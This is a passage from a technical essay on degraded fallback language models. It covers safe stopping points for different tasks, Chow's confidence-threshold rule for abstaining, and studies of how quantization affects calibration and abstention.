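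Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the lane quickly because it had been heavily criticized for cars that stopped and blocked streets. Those complaints can be reconciled with the lesson of the crash, because a stationary car obstructs an ambulance over minutes, whereas Cruise's staff needed only a few more seconds to see that somebody was under the car.

Stolte and colleagues describe a design called Safe Halt, from a German research project, in which stopping the car depends less on the part that has failed. While the car is working normally, its main software keeps planning an emergency route to a stopping place. If the main software fails, a separate module follows the latest route, using its own obstacle detection to adjust the speed. An agent's developer can copy the idea by requiring a tested script for undoing the work before it begins, and by having ordinary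 software run the script so that the degraded model doesn't have to improvise a recovery.

### Four tasks for a language model

How much harm a stop does depends on the task and on how far the system has got with it.

| Task | Safe state | Last harmless point to stop | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | The user knows they have no answer and can look elsewhere | Before the user sees anything they could act on | Fail-safe |
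| Half-finished database migration | All the data in the old form, or all of it in the new | Before live software starts using the new form | Fail-safe up to that point, then fail-operational until the switch is complete |
| Conversation with a person in crisis | The person is in contact with someone who can help | Before the person starts to confide | Fail-degraded |
| Long coding job | The last saved version that passes its tests | Before the changes reach code that other people use | Fail-degraded until the next save, then fail-safe |

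Deciding whether stopping is safe is easiest for factual questions. A student who asks for the date of a medieval treaty and gets "I'm not sure" loses a minute or two looking it up. But because chatbots display their replies as they write them, software that may abstain should decide whether to answer before it displays any text. If a nurse reads "the maximum is 4 grams" and the reply cuts off before "per day", the partial answer is worse than no answer, because the nurse could mistake the daily limit for the limit on a single dose. How likely an answer must be to be correct before the system gives it depends on the harm a wrong answer could do.

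Suppose an online shop's database stores each customer's full name in one column, and the shop asks an agent to split it into two. The agent adds the new columns, copies the names across, checks them, switches the shop's servers to the new columns and deletes the old one. Stopping during the copying does no harm because the servers still use the old column. If the agent stops halfway through the switch, some servers save new customers in the old column and others in the new ones, so the two sets of names differ more with each new customer. Once the agent has deleted the old column, only a backup can restore it.

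Databases can provide part of the safe state. Many let a program group its changes into a transaction, and if the connection drops before the transaction ends, the database undoes all the changes in it. But a transaction covers only the database, not the shop's servers, and in some systems, including MySQL, it can't undo a change to a table's structure.

After the switch begins, the job needs to be fail-operational. A degraded model can't ensure that alone, because it is working below its normal level. The system around it can, if a prepared script or an undamaged model finishes the switch, just as motor B takes over the steering. Asking the degraded model to clean up may be the worst option. If it has lost its record of which names it copied, it could delete good data while trying to repair the damage, much as Cruise's car did further harm by trying to reach a safer place.

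Suppose someone tells a chatbot late at night that they are thinking of suicide, and the service reaches a usage limit and switches to a smaller model. Stopping there would leave the person alone just after they confided in the chatbot. The service could have shown them a crisis line and ended the chat with little harm before they confided, but now there is no clear point at which it can safely stop, because it usually can't confirm that the person has reached anyone else.

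Carrying on as normal is dangerous too. Several of the compressed models that Kadadekar tested refused far fewer harmful requests while largely keeping their general quality, and in this conversation a single harmful answer could be fatal. This suggests a fail-degraded design, in which the weaker model keeps replying but its role is deliberately narrow. It asks whether the person is in immediate danger, gives the number of a crisis line or the emergency services, and encourages them to contact someone they trust. It abstains from anything that needs more skill, such as advice about changing a medication. An operator could also avoid the problem by exempting such conversations from the usage limit, so that the stronger model continues them.

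Stopping is safer in the coding job. Suppose an agent is spending eight hours rewriting a company's payment software on a branch, a separate copy of the code that customers never touch. If it saves a tested version every half hour, stopping loses at most half an hour of work. Continuing is riskier than it looks, because a degraded agent can spend hours building on a mistake. During the memory bug of spring 2026, Claude Code kept editing programs after losing the reasoning behind its choices. Tests may not expose this damage, since each change can work by itself while the overall design stops making sense.

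A reasonable rule is for the agent to finish the small change it is making, make no new design decisions, save its work with a note of what is uncertain, and stop. This still causes delay. An agent that stops at 11 p.m. and waits for someone who starts work at 9 a.m. loses ten hours, and a company that loses enough nights this way will be tempted to disable the rule.

### What laws, standards and developers ask for

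The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) calls for organisations to demonstrate that an AI system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. The framework does not specify a safe state for each kind of task, so organisations have to work that out themselves.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act sets a binding requirement that high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans". The word "may" allows for a fail-operational or fail-degraded design. Article 14 is less flexible. It requires that a human overseer be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A button that only cuts off the agent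 would therefore not be enough for the shop's database.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, 2026, changed the timetable for the part of the Act that contains them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The obligations now start on December 2, 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for those embedded in products, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). A study aid that only answers questions would probably fall outside the high-risk category anyway.

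Developers' own rules address the four tasks more directly. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, warns that excessive caution has real downsides. On long autonomous jobs, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to keep working while it waits for a person, but to take special care just before a destructive action, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. In the database example, those moments come before the switch and before the deletion. Claude should also direct users to emergency services when a life is at risk, whatever else an operator has restricted. This is close to the narrow job proposed above for the crisis conversation. The document doesn't fully cover some of Anthropic's specialised models, so an operator who uses one as a fallback shouldn't assume that it follows the same rules.

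The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, roughly ranked outcomes for uncertain questions from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking fits the student's question well, since giving no answer there is a harmless middle outcome. But it doesn't cover an action abandoned halfway, which in the shop's case could be worse than finishing the job or never starting it.

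Rules for driverless cars also cover restarting. Kröger and Brettin report that under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after self-checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. An ISO standard always requires a human to be involved. The rules contain little other detail, although Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a car might have stopped, each of which affects what should happen next. Operators of AI agents would do well to at least require confirmation that the cause is gone. If a coding agent stopped because its host was serving a damaged copy of the model, a successful new request doesn't show that the copy has changed, so someone should check before the agent resumes.

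## Setting the confidence below which the system should decline

Even when declining is safe, as it usually is with a factual question, an operator must set the minimum probability of being correct that an answer needs before the system gives it. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. The same reasoning applies to a language model that can abstain.

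### Deriving the rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer costs *c* points and abstaining is worth *u* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, while abstaining earns *u*. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c* ≥ *u*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *c*) ≥ *c* + *u*, so the system should answer when

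*p* ≥ (*c* + *u*) / (1 + *c*)

The right-hand side is the threshold. If abstaining scores zero and a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrong answer loses four times as many points as a right one gains, the threshold is 0.8.

This formula does not include the system's capability. A wrong date for a medieval treaty does the same damage to a student's essay whether the full model or a 4-bit copy supplied it. Degradation lowers *p*, so the weaker model abstains more often under the same rule.

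The rule also requires the system to know only whether its confidence is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because the system answers either way. A degraded model can therefore misjudge its confidence without harm, as long as its estimate stays on the correct side of the threshold.

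According to *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), the cost of rejecting has to lie between the cost of a right prediction and the cost of a wrong one. In the notation used here, *u* must be less than 1 and more than −*c*. Outside that range, the system should either always abstain or always answer.

### A worked example

Let *c* be 4 and *u* be 0, so the threshold is 0.8. Suppose we give the full model and a degraded copy the same 100 questions, and assume for now that each model's confidence in an answer equals its chance of being right.

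| Model | Questions | Chance of being right | Average score if answered | Decision | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Answer | 52.5 |
| Full | 20 | 0.85 | 0.25 | Answer | 5 |
| Full | 10 | 0.5 | −1.5 | Abstain | 0 |
| Degraded | 40 | 0.95 | 0.75 | Answer | 30 |
| Degraded | 30 | 0.7 | −0.5 | Abstain | 0 |
| Degraded | 30 | 0.4 | −2 | Abstain | 0 |

At the same threshold, the full model scores 57.5 with 90% coverage, and the degraded model scores 30 with 40% coverage. The 27.5-point drop comes from the lost capability, and no other threshold would recover it. If the degraded model answered everything, it would score −45.

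Suppose the degraded model is overconfident and assigns 0.9 confidence to the questions it has a 0.7 chance of getting right. It answers all 30 of them and gets 21 right and nine wrong, which lowers its score from 30 to 15.

An operator who knows only that the model is degraded might instead raise the threshold to 0.96 for every question. The model then answers nothing and scores 0, which is worse than the overconfident model scored without any correction. On the 40 questions it was most likely to get right, it avoids two wrong answers but loses 38 right ones. A smaller increase would have done no harm here, because the degraded model has no questions with confidence between 0.8 and 0.95. Real confidence scores are more spread out, so even a small increase usually loses some answers worth giving.

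### What should move the threshold

The value of abstaining depends on what happens to the question afterward. Suppose the degraded model can pass it to a stronger system that is right 90% of the time. That system's answer is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 points on average. If the delay subtracts 0.025 points, *u* is 0.475 and the threshold rises to 4.475/5, or 0.895. Without this penalty, the threshold would equal the stronger system's accuracy, 0.9. The degraded model still answers the 40 questions it is most confident about and defers the other 60, for a total of 58.5 points. The stronger system's accuracy should be measured on questions like the ones it will receive, which are likely to be harder than average.

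Abstaining can also do harm. Suppose a nurse needs to know a dose immediately and can't reach a pharmacist or a reference book, so we set *u*, the score for abstaining, to −1. The threshold then falls to 0.6. The model should now answer questions on which its confidence is 0.7, because answering loses half a point on average, while abstaining loses a full point. It should still abstain when its confidence is 0.4, because answering would lose two points on average.

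When a fallback model is running because the main one is down, there may be no stronger system to defer to. In that case abstaining is less useful, so the confidence threshold should be lower, even though operators are most inclined to raise it during an outage.

The harm done by an error varies from question to question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, observe that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for rejecting differs for each input. An operator can likewise set a higher threshold for questions about drug doses than for questions about medieval history on the same model.

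Irreversible actions raise *c*. When the agent is about to delete the old column of names from the shop's database and has a tested backup, the harm from a mistaken deletion might be four times the benefit of a correct one, which gives a threshold of 0.8. If there is no backup and the harm is 49 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.98. Making a backup first may be better than demanding near-certainty, because it lowers *c* and lets the agent continue.

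Degradation can raise *c* indirectly. If an agent has lost the record it needs to undo its edits, a mistaken edit does more harm, so the threshold for editing should be higher. The threshold for answering factual questions doesn't need to change.

A higher threshold is justified when errors have become more harmful or when someone more capable can answer instead. Raising it only because the model has become weaker is a mistake if its confidence still matches how often it is right.

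### Whether models obey a stated rule

The easiest way to apply a threshold would be to write it into the prompt. Kalai and colleagues propose doing this in evaluations, because the usual scoring gives no credit for "I don't know" and so rewards guessing. They put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with the scoring rule attached. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they remained much too confident, and at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

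Smaller models follow the rule less well. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, about the size of many fallback models. Moon told each model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below a given threshold, and that it would earn partial credit equal to the threshold for abstaining. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more, but on 500 questions their average abstention rate fell by 5.5 percentage points.

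Adding one line to the prompt had a far larger effect. When Moon told the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", abstention at a threshold of 0.75 rose from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The models were mostly reacting to the offer of a particular reply, though an operator who saw the rise to 91% might conclude that they were applying the threshold.

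The models might have failed because they didn't know their own chances of being right. To check, Moon showed each model its own answer to 50 questions, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly. Two of the models weighed their own opinion of the answer about as heavily as the stated probability, so their results don't completely separate failure to apply the threshold from misjudgment of their own accuracy. Two larger models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4, did better on this test, at 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on ordinary questions rose by only about 3 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

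Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had more success with a fuller prompt. They told the model it would score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", asked it for a confidence figure, and gave it five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. They tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions, many about obscure facts. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions with a plain prompt and 56% with the fuller one, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. It still gave 81% of the answers it would have got right, so it was reasonably good at choosing which questions to decline.

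GPT-5 mini still did not follow the rule. Those payoffs imply a threshold of (1 + 0.4)/(1 + 1), or 0.7, but only about 64% of the answers it gave were right. It scored about 4,823 points, whereas replying "I don't know" to every question would have earned 5,707.

The size of the payoffs hardly affected whether the model answered. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8 should raise the confidence threshold for answering from 0.6 to 0.9, yet GPT-5 mini's coverage rose slightly, from 58.9% to 60.5%. In another test, Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, so the model should have answered only when it was more than 99% confident. The share of wrong answers rose from 41.8% to 42.5%. When they offered 40 points for abstaining and one for a right answer, the model should never have answered, but it still gave 68% of the answers it would have got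 right.

Telling a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure is riskier. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of PopQA questions and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%.

None of these experiments was designed to test a damaged model, and all of them used short factual questions. However, Moon found that running one 7-billion-parameter model in 8 bits slightly lowered its score at a threshold of 0.75. The results give little reason to expect a fallback model to apply a confidence threshold just because its prompt contains one. Training can teach abstention more directly, but it also introduces problems.

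### Applying the threshold outside the model

Ordinary software can reliably compare a confidence score with a threshold. In Moon's version, the model first answers every question, then judges in a fresh chat whether the proposed answer is correct. The software reads the probability the model gives to "true". This raw score isn't reliable as a probability, so the software converts it using a sample of graded answers. If answers in the sample with a raw score of 0.95 were right 70% of the time, the software treats 0.95 as 0.7. It shows the answer only if the converted score exceeds the threshold.

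With this arrangement, raising the threshold cannot increase coverage. The 12 models answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" prompt, they answered 7 to 9% at all three thresholds. The software's decisions scored clearly higher than the prompt's at 0.5, but at 0.75 the difference was too small to be sure of.

The conversion may not remain valid when conditions change. Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA. At a threshold of 0.75, the software then answered 29% of the questions and scored lower than it would have by always abstaining. When Moon instead fitted the conversion on PopQA and applied it to TriviaQA, it erred toward caution, and the software still beat the prompt at a threshold of 0.5.

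Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had the same difficulty with a more elaborate filter. They trained a separate selector to judge Qwen3 14B's answers. On TriviaQA, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 14.5%, compared with a filter based on the model's own calibrated confidence. On a second set of questions, with the calibration carried over unchanged, the selector still beat the filter but scored worse than always abstaining would have.

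Compressing a model could make a conversion fitted to the original go wrong in a similar way, although both studies changed the questions and not the model.

### A margin for unknown calibration

Chow assumed that the probabilities are known exactly, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes, but in practice they usually aren't. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that his rule stops giving the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. An operator who has just switched to a compressed copy may not know how large the errors are, in which case it is reasonable to require extra confidence for a while.

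The size of this margin should depend on how much the model is likely to overstate its confidence. Suppose it reports 0.9, and the operator thinks such answers are equally likely to be right 90% or 70% of the time. Answering gains 0.5 points in the first case and loses 0.5 in the second, so the operator breaks even on average. The average score depends only on the average probability of being right, which here is 0.8, the same as the threshold. If the operator thinks 70% is more likely, the model should abstain. In general, if the model overstates its confidence by *m* on average, it should answer when its stated confidence is at least the threshold plus *m*. An operator who wants protection against the worst case will need a larger margin and will lose more correct answers.

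The worked example shows how much the size of the margin matters. The overconfident model scored 15 because it estimated a 0.9 chance of being right on questions where its real chance was 0.7. A margin of 0.12 raises the required confidence to 0.92, which excludes those questions, keeps the 40 good ones and restores the score to 30. A margin of 0.16 raises the required confidence to 0.96, and the score falls to 0.

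Unlike a higher threshold, a margin of this kind is temporary. The threshold depends on how harmful errors and abstentions are, so it should stay in place until that changes. The margin is needed only because nobody has yet measured how reliable the degraded copy's reported confidence is. Once the operator has graded enough of its answers, the software can correct that confidence, for example by treating a reported 0.9 as 0.7, and go back to requiring 0.8.

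Moon found that, for one 7-billion-parameter model at a threshold of 0.75, an external threshold did worse than always abstaining when fitted on 100 graded answers, but better when fitted on 200. Fitting it on all 2,540 available answers improved the score only a little more. An operator who can grade a few hundred of the degraded copy's answers to the product's own questions may therefore need the margin for only a day or two.

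## Checking whether confidence still matches accuracy

Once an operator has graded a few hundred of a degraded copy's answers, they can check whether its confidence scores are still usable. The scores may no longer match the copy's accuracy. For example, answers given at 90% confidence may be right only 70% of the time. Wrong answers may also no longer get lower scores than right ones. Recalibrating the scores corrects the first problem but not the second.

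### Level and ordering

Researchers usually measure the level with expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. If bin *i* holds *nᵢ* of the *N* answers, with accuracy *aᵢ* and average confidence *sᵢ*, then

calibration error = Σ (*nᵢ* / *N*) × |*aᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

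A copy that gives every answer at 80% confidence and gets 60% of them right has a calibration error of 0.2.

The usual measure of ordering is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. An AUROC of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and below 0.5 wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones.

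Suppose two compressed copies each get 60 of 100 questions right.

| Copy | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 50 | 45 |
| A | 0.90 | 50 | 15 |
| B | 0.95 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 0.90 | 50 | 30 |

Copies A and B have similar calibration errors (0.345 and 0.325), but A's AUROC is 0.81 and B's is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.8 and a four-point penalty for each wrong answer, both copies answer every question and score −100.

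Suppose the operator replaces each confidence score with the accuracy observed at that score. A's 0.99 becomes 0.9 and its 0.90 becomes 0.3, so it answers 50 questions and gets 25 points. Both of B's scores become 0.6, so B is now perfectly calibrated but abstains on every question.

### Rounding two small models

Khan and colleagues at Intel ran two studies that show how both properties change as a model is quantized to fewer bits. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and Allan Kevin T, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which have 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The questions came from two school science tests, from MMLU, and from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The study simulated the simplest form of quantization, rounding to the nearest value.

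| Bits | 0.6B: accuracy | 0.6B: answers changed | 1.7B: accuracy | 1.7B: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 49.5% | – | 67.5% | – |
| 6 | 49.8% | 15.8% | 67.6% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 47.3% | 32.4% | 65.1% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 39.6% | 44.0% | 60.8% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 74.3% | not run | not run |

The changes are relative to the 8-bit copy, which was almost as accurate as the 16-bit original. For the 0.6B model, the two gave different answers 5.0% of the time. At 3 bits the model was guessing. The 4-bit copies in the table used finer rounding scales than the others. With the coarser scales, the 0.6B model's accuracy at 4 bits was only 36.8%.

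Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured the confidence of the same two models on 1,200 questions from the same four tests. They defined a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter it chose.

| Model | Bits | Average confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16 | 68% | 49% | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 0.6B | 6 | 68% | 51% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
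| 0.6B | 4 | 68% | 35% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 0.6B | 3 | 77% | 25% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1.7B | 16 | 91% | 67% | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 1.7B | 6 | 93% | 68% | 0.24 | 0.78 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 90% | 62% | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| 1.7B | 3 | 62% | 27% | 0.35 | 0.50 |

At 6 bits, neither property got noticeably worse. At 4 bits, the smaller model lost 14 points of accuracy but stayed just as confident, and its ordering was nearly useless. At 3 bits, the smaller model was more confident than the original even though it was guessing at random. The larger model kept most of its ordering at 4 bits, so a bit width that makes one model's confidence unreliable can be tolerable for another.

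*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) found that 4-bit rounding lowers the confidence a model gives to the true answer, especially on questions where the original model was already unsure. The model can still be as confident as before in the answer it gives, because the probability lost by the true answer can go to a false one.

### Correcting the level

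Khan and Allan Kevin T also tested how well recalibration works. They used half the questions to fit a conversion from the 8-bit copy's raw scores to probabilities of being right, then tested it on the other half. The conversion combined the probability of the top option, its lead over the second, and the entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly over the options.

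| Model | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.181 | 0.014 | 0.680 | 0.682 |
| 1.7B | 0.212 | 0.021 | 0.766 | 0.765 |

The calibration error almost disappeared, and the ordering did not change. A conversion based on entropy alone did nearly as well for the smaller model, with an error of 0.032, but left an error of 0.073 for the larger one.

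The ordering of questions by entropy limits how much the system gains by abstaining. When each model answered only the half of the questions with the lowest entropy, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 62.3% for the 0.6B model and from 67.9% to 85.5% for the 1.7B model. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, a recalibrated 0.6B model would have to abstain on most questions.

An operator should fit the conversion on the degraded copy rather than the original. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) did this for three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, setting each copy's threshold from its own answers. The measured risk of error stayed below the 10% target at every precision. Coverage, the share of questions answered, was more sensitive to reduced precision, as it should be when a model has lost knowledge.

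Checking the ordering may take more graded answers than the operator expects. With about 4,200 questions, Khan and Allan Kevin T could estimate the 0.6B model's AUROC to within about ±0.016. With 400, the uncertainty would be roughly ±0.05, so an operator could detect a collapse like the small model's at 4 bits but not a loss as small as the larger model's.

### Asking again

If the ordering is poor, the operator needs new information about each answer. Khan and Allan Kevin T tried to get it from a second copy of the same model. They had the 8-bit copy answer and a lower-precision copy read the same question, then treated disagreement between the two as a sign of error.

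The second copy added almost nothing. For the 0.6B model, the best version of this signal, from a 6-bit copy, had an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of the 8-bit answer, which requires no second copy. For the 1.7B model, the AUROCs were 0.766 and 0.767, respectively. Copies with random noise in their weights were about as informative as rounded ones, so rounding doesn't seem to reveal anything special about a question.

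With a 3-bit copy, one measure of disagreement had an AUROC of 0.41, which means the 3-bit and 8-bit copies tended to differ more on right answers than on wrong ones. A copy that is nearly guessing spreads its probability widely, so it differs most from the 8-bit copy when the 8-bit copy is very confident, and confident answers are more often right. An operator who treated disagreement with a badly damaged copy as a warning would discard the better answers.

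Asking the same model again with the options in a different order worked better. The probability it then gave to its first answer had an AUROC of 0.732 for the 0.6B model and 0.809 for the 1.7B model. Khan, Logesh L and Misri illustrate why this helps with a question about what would be most useful at home during a power failure. The 4-bit 0.6B model chose option A in all four orders they tried, so it was right only when A was "flashlights and extra batteries". When they averaged the four sets of probabilities, the bias toward A cancelled out and the flashlights came first.

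Across all the questions, averaging four orders raised that copy's accuracy from 35% to 48% and its AUROC from 0.56 to 0.66, and cut its calibration error from 0.33 to 0.09. At 3 bits, where the model had no knowledge left to recover, averaging cut the calibration error from 0.51 to 0.05 but barely changed accuracy or AUROC. Averaging four orders takes four passes through the model, and a single pass of the 6-bit copy was more accurate with less computation. Reordering is therefore most useful when there isn't enough memory for a better copy, and it works only for multiple-choice questions.

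### Passing uncertain questions to the larger model

The same scores can be used to choose which questions to defer. Khan and Allan Kevin T calculated what would happen if the 0.6B model passed its most uncertain 20% of questions to the 1.7B model. Choosing those questions by entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.68, raised overall accuracy from 49.5% to 53.9%. Choosing them at random raised it to 53.0%, so most of the gain came from using the larger model, not from selecting questions by entropy. Selecting by disagreement between copies gave 54.7%, and selecting by reordered options gave 56.7%.

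However, the extra signals use more resources than the deferrals they guide. Sending 20% of questions to the larger model requires reading 0.64 times as many weights as a pass through the small one, while a second pass with reordered options requires a full pass. For the same total number of weights read, an operator could skip the second pass and use entropy to choose 51% of the questions to send to the larger model, which would raise accuracy to 61.3%.

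### Larger models

Both of these studies used very small models and a crude form of rounding. *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with two standard 4-bit methods. The error in the models' confidence rose in 41 of 48 measurements. Most of the increases were small, but one measure of error for Llama 3.1 8B rose by 48%.

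These figures reflect both whether the overall level of confidence matches accuracy and whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. One of the two measures is effectively the average gap between an answer's confidence and its result, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A perfectly calibrated model that is 70% sure of every answer would score 0.42 on it. Some of the reported increase may therefore come from lower accuracy or from confidence that is worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, neither of which recalibration can fix. Zhong and colleagues' remedy, a short sequence of trained values added to the prompt, reduced the error in 38 of 48 measurements but raised one measure for Qwen2.5 7B by 40 to 53%.

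Mild rounding of the weights in a model the size of Llama 3 8B seems to mostly preserve how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) tested that model on the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits. AUROC, which measures this separation, rose from 0.68 to 0.71 on arts and literature, fell from 0.67 to 0.63 on geography, and changed less on history and science. On a different measure, which adjusts for each subject's difficulty, arts and literature went from the best score of any subject to the worst. AUROC is probably the better measure for an operator comparing two copies, because the adjustment is unstable when a model has trouble with a subject.

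It is hard to predict whether a degraded model will become more or less confident. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that models quantized to 4 bits were slightly less confident than their originals in most cases. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) tested models that handle images and text. Quantization often improved calibration in models trained on curated data and worsened it in models trained on noisy web data.

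All of these experiments concern rounded numbers. A model with less time to reason, or one whose cache has lost the relevant passage, may fail differently. An operator who runs a system under such limits should measure its calibration error and AUROC with them in place.

### Whether confidence controls abstention

Software that compares a confidence score with a threshold makes worse decisions when the score is faulty. When a model decides for itself whether to abstain, a faulty score matters only if the model's confidence influences that decision. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does.

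Researchers first gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded its confidence, which they recalibrated using separate questions. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that urged caution. The model abstained on 56.6% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain far better than the difficulty of the question did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. That figure is specific to this model and prompt, and the shift from abstaining to answering was gradual as confidence rose.

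This caution led GPT-4o to give 229 fewer wrong answers than before, but also 337 fewer right ones. The trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations of another model, Gemma 3 27B. As in Lim and colleagues' experiment, they calculated the difference between two average activations, here for high- and low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted it while the model responded to new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence by the most they tried, and on 7.0% when they raised it. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% in the first case and 53.7% in the second.

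Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers. This percentage is less informative than it looks because they used the probability the model gave to abstaining both to measure confidence in that option and, in part, to choose the high- and low-confidence questions. The intervention may therefore have directly affected the choice to abstain as well as confidence in the answers. The first experiment avoids this problem because the researchers recorded confidence before the model had the option to abstain.

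The researchers also told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold. Unlike the small models in Moon's experiments, it abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%. Gemma mostly ignored the same instruction until the researchers reworded it.

None of these models was degraded. If the result also holds for degraded models, a copy that loses accuracy but keeps its confidence, as the 0.6B model did at 4 bits, will continue to answer questions it should now decline. Some models may hardly use their confidence to decide whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

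### Whether smaller models are worse at abstaining

A fallback model is usually smaller than the model it replaces, but its size alone doesn't make it worse at recognising what it doesn't know. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
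| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

gpt-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini could answer about the same number of questions correctly, but o4-mini guessed on nearly all the others. Training is a more likely explanation than size because the usual grading rewards guessing, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also argue in the accompanying paper. Even gpt-5-thinking-mini gave more wrong answers than right ones, so it would have scored higher by always abstaining if a wrong answer lost as many points as a right one gained.

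OpenAI also argues that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. A model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. A compressed model is more like the second, since it may retain only part of a fact.

More recent comparisons also show large differences between models of similar size. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) tested 14 models in August 2026 on 3,000 questions designed to be beyond their knowledge. The questions asked about invented people, events after the models' training, very obscure facts, or values blacked out of a document. The score penalizes false answers given without a hedge.

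| Model | Abstained or hedged | False answers without a hedge | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 74% | 16% | 0.14 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 86% | 11% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 50% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28% | 63% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 65% | 0.70 |

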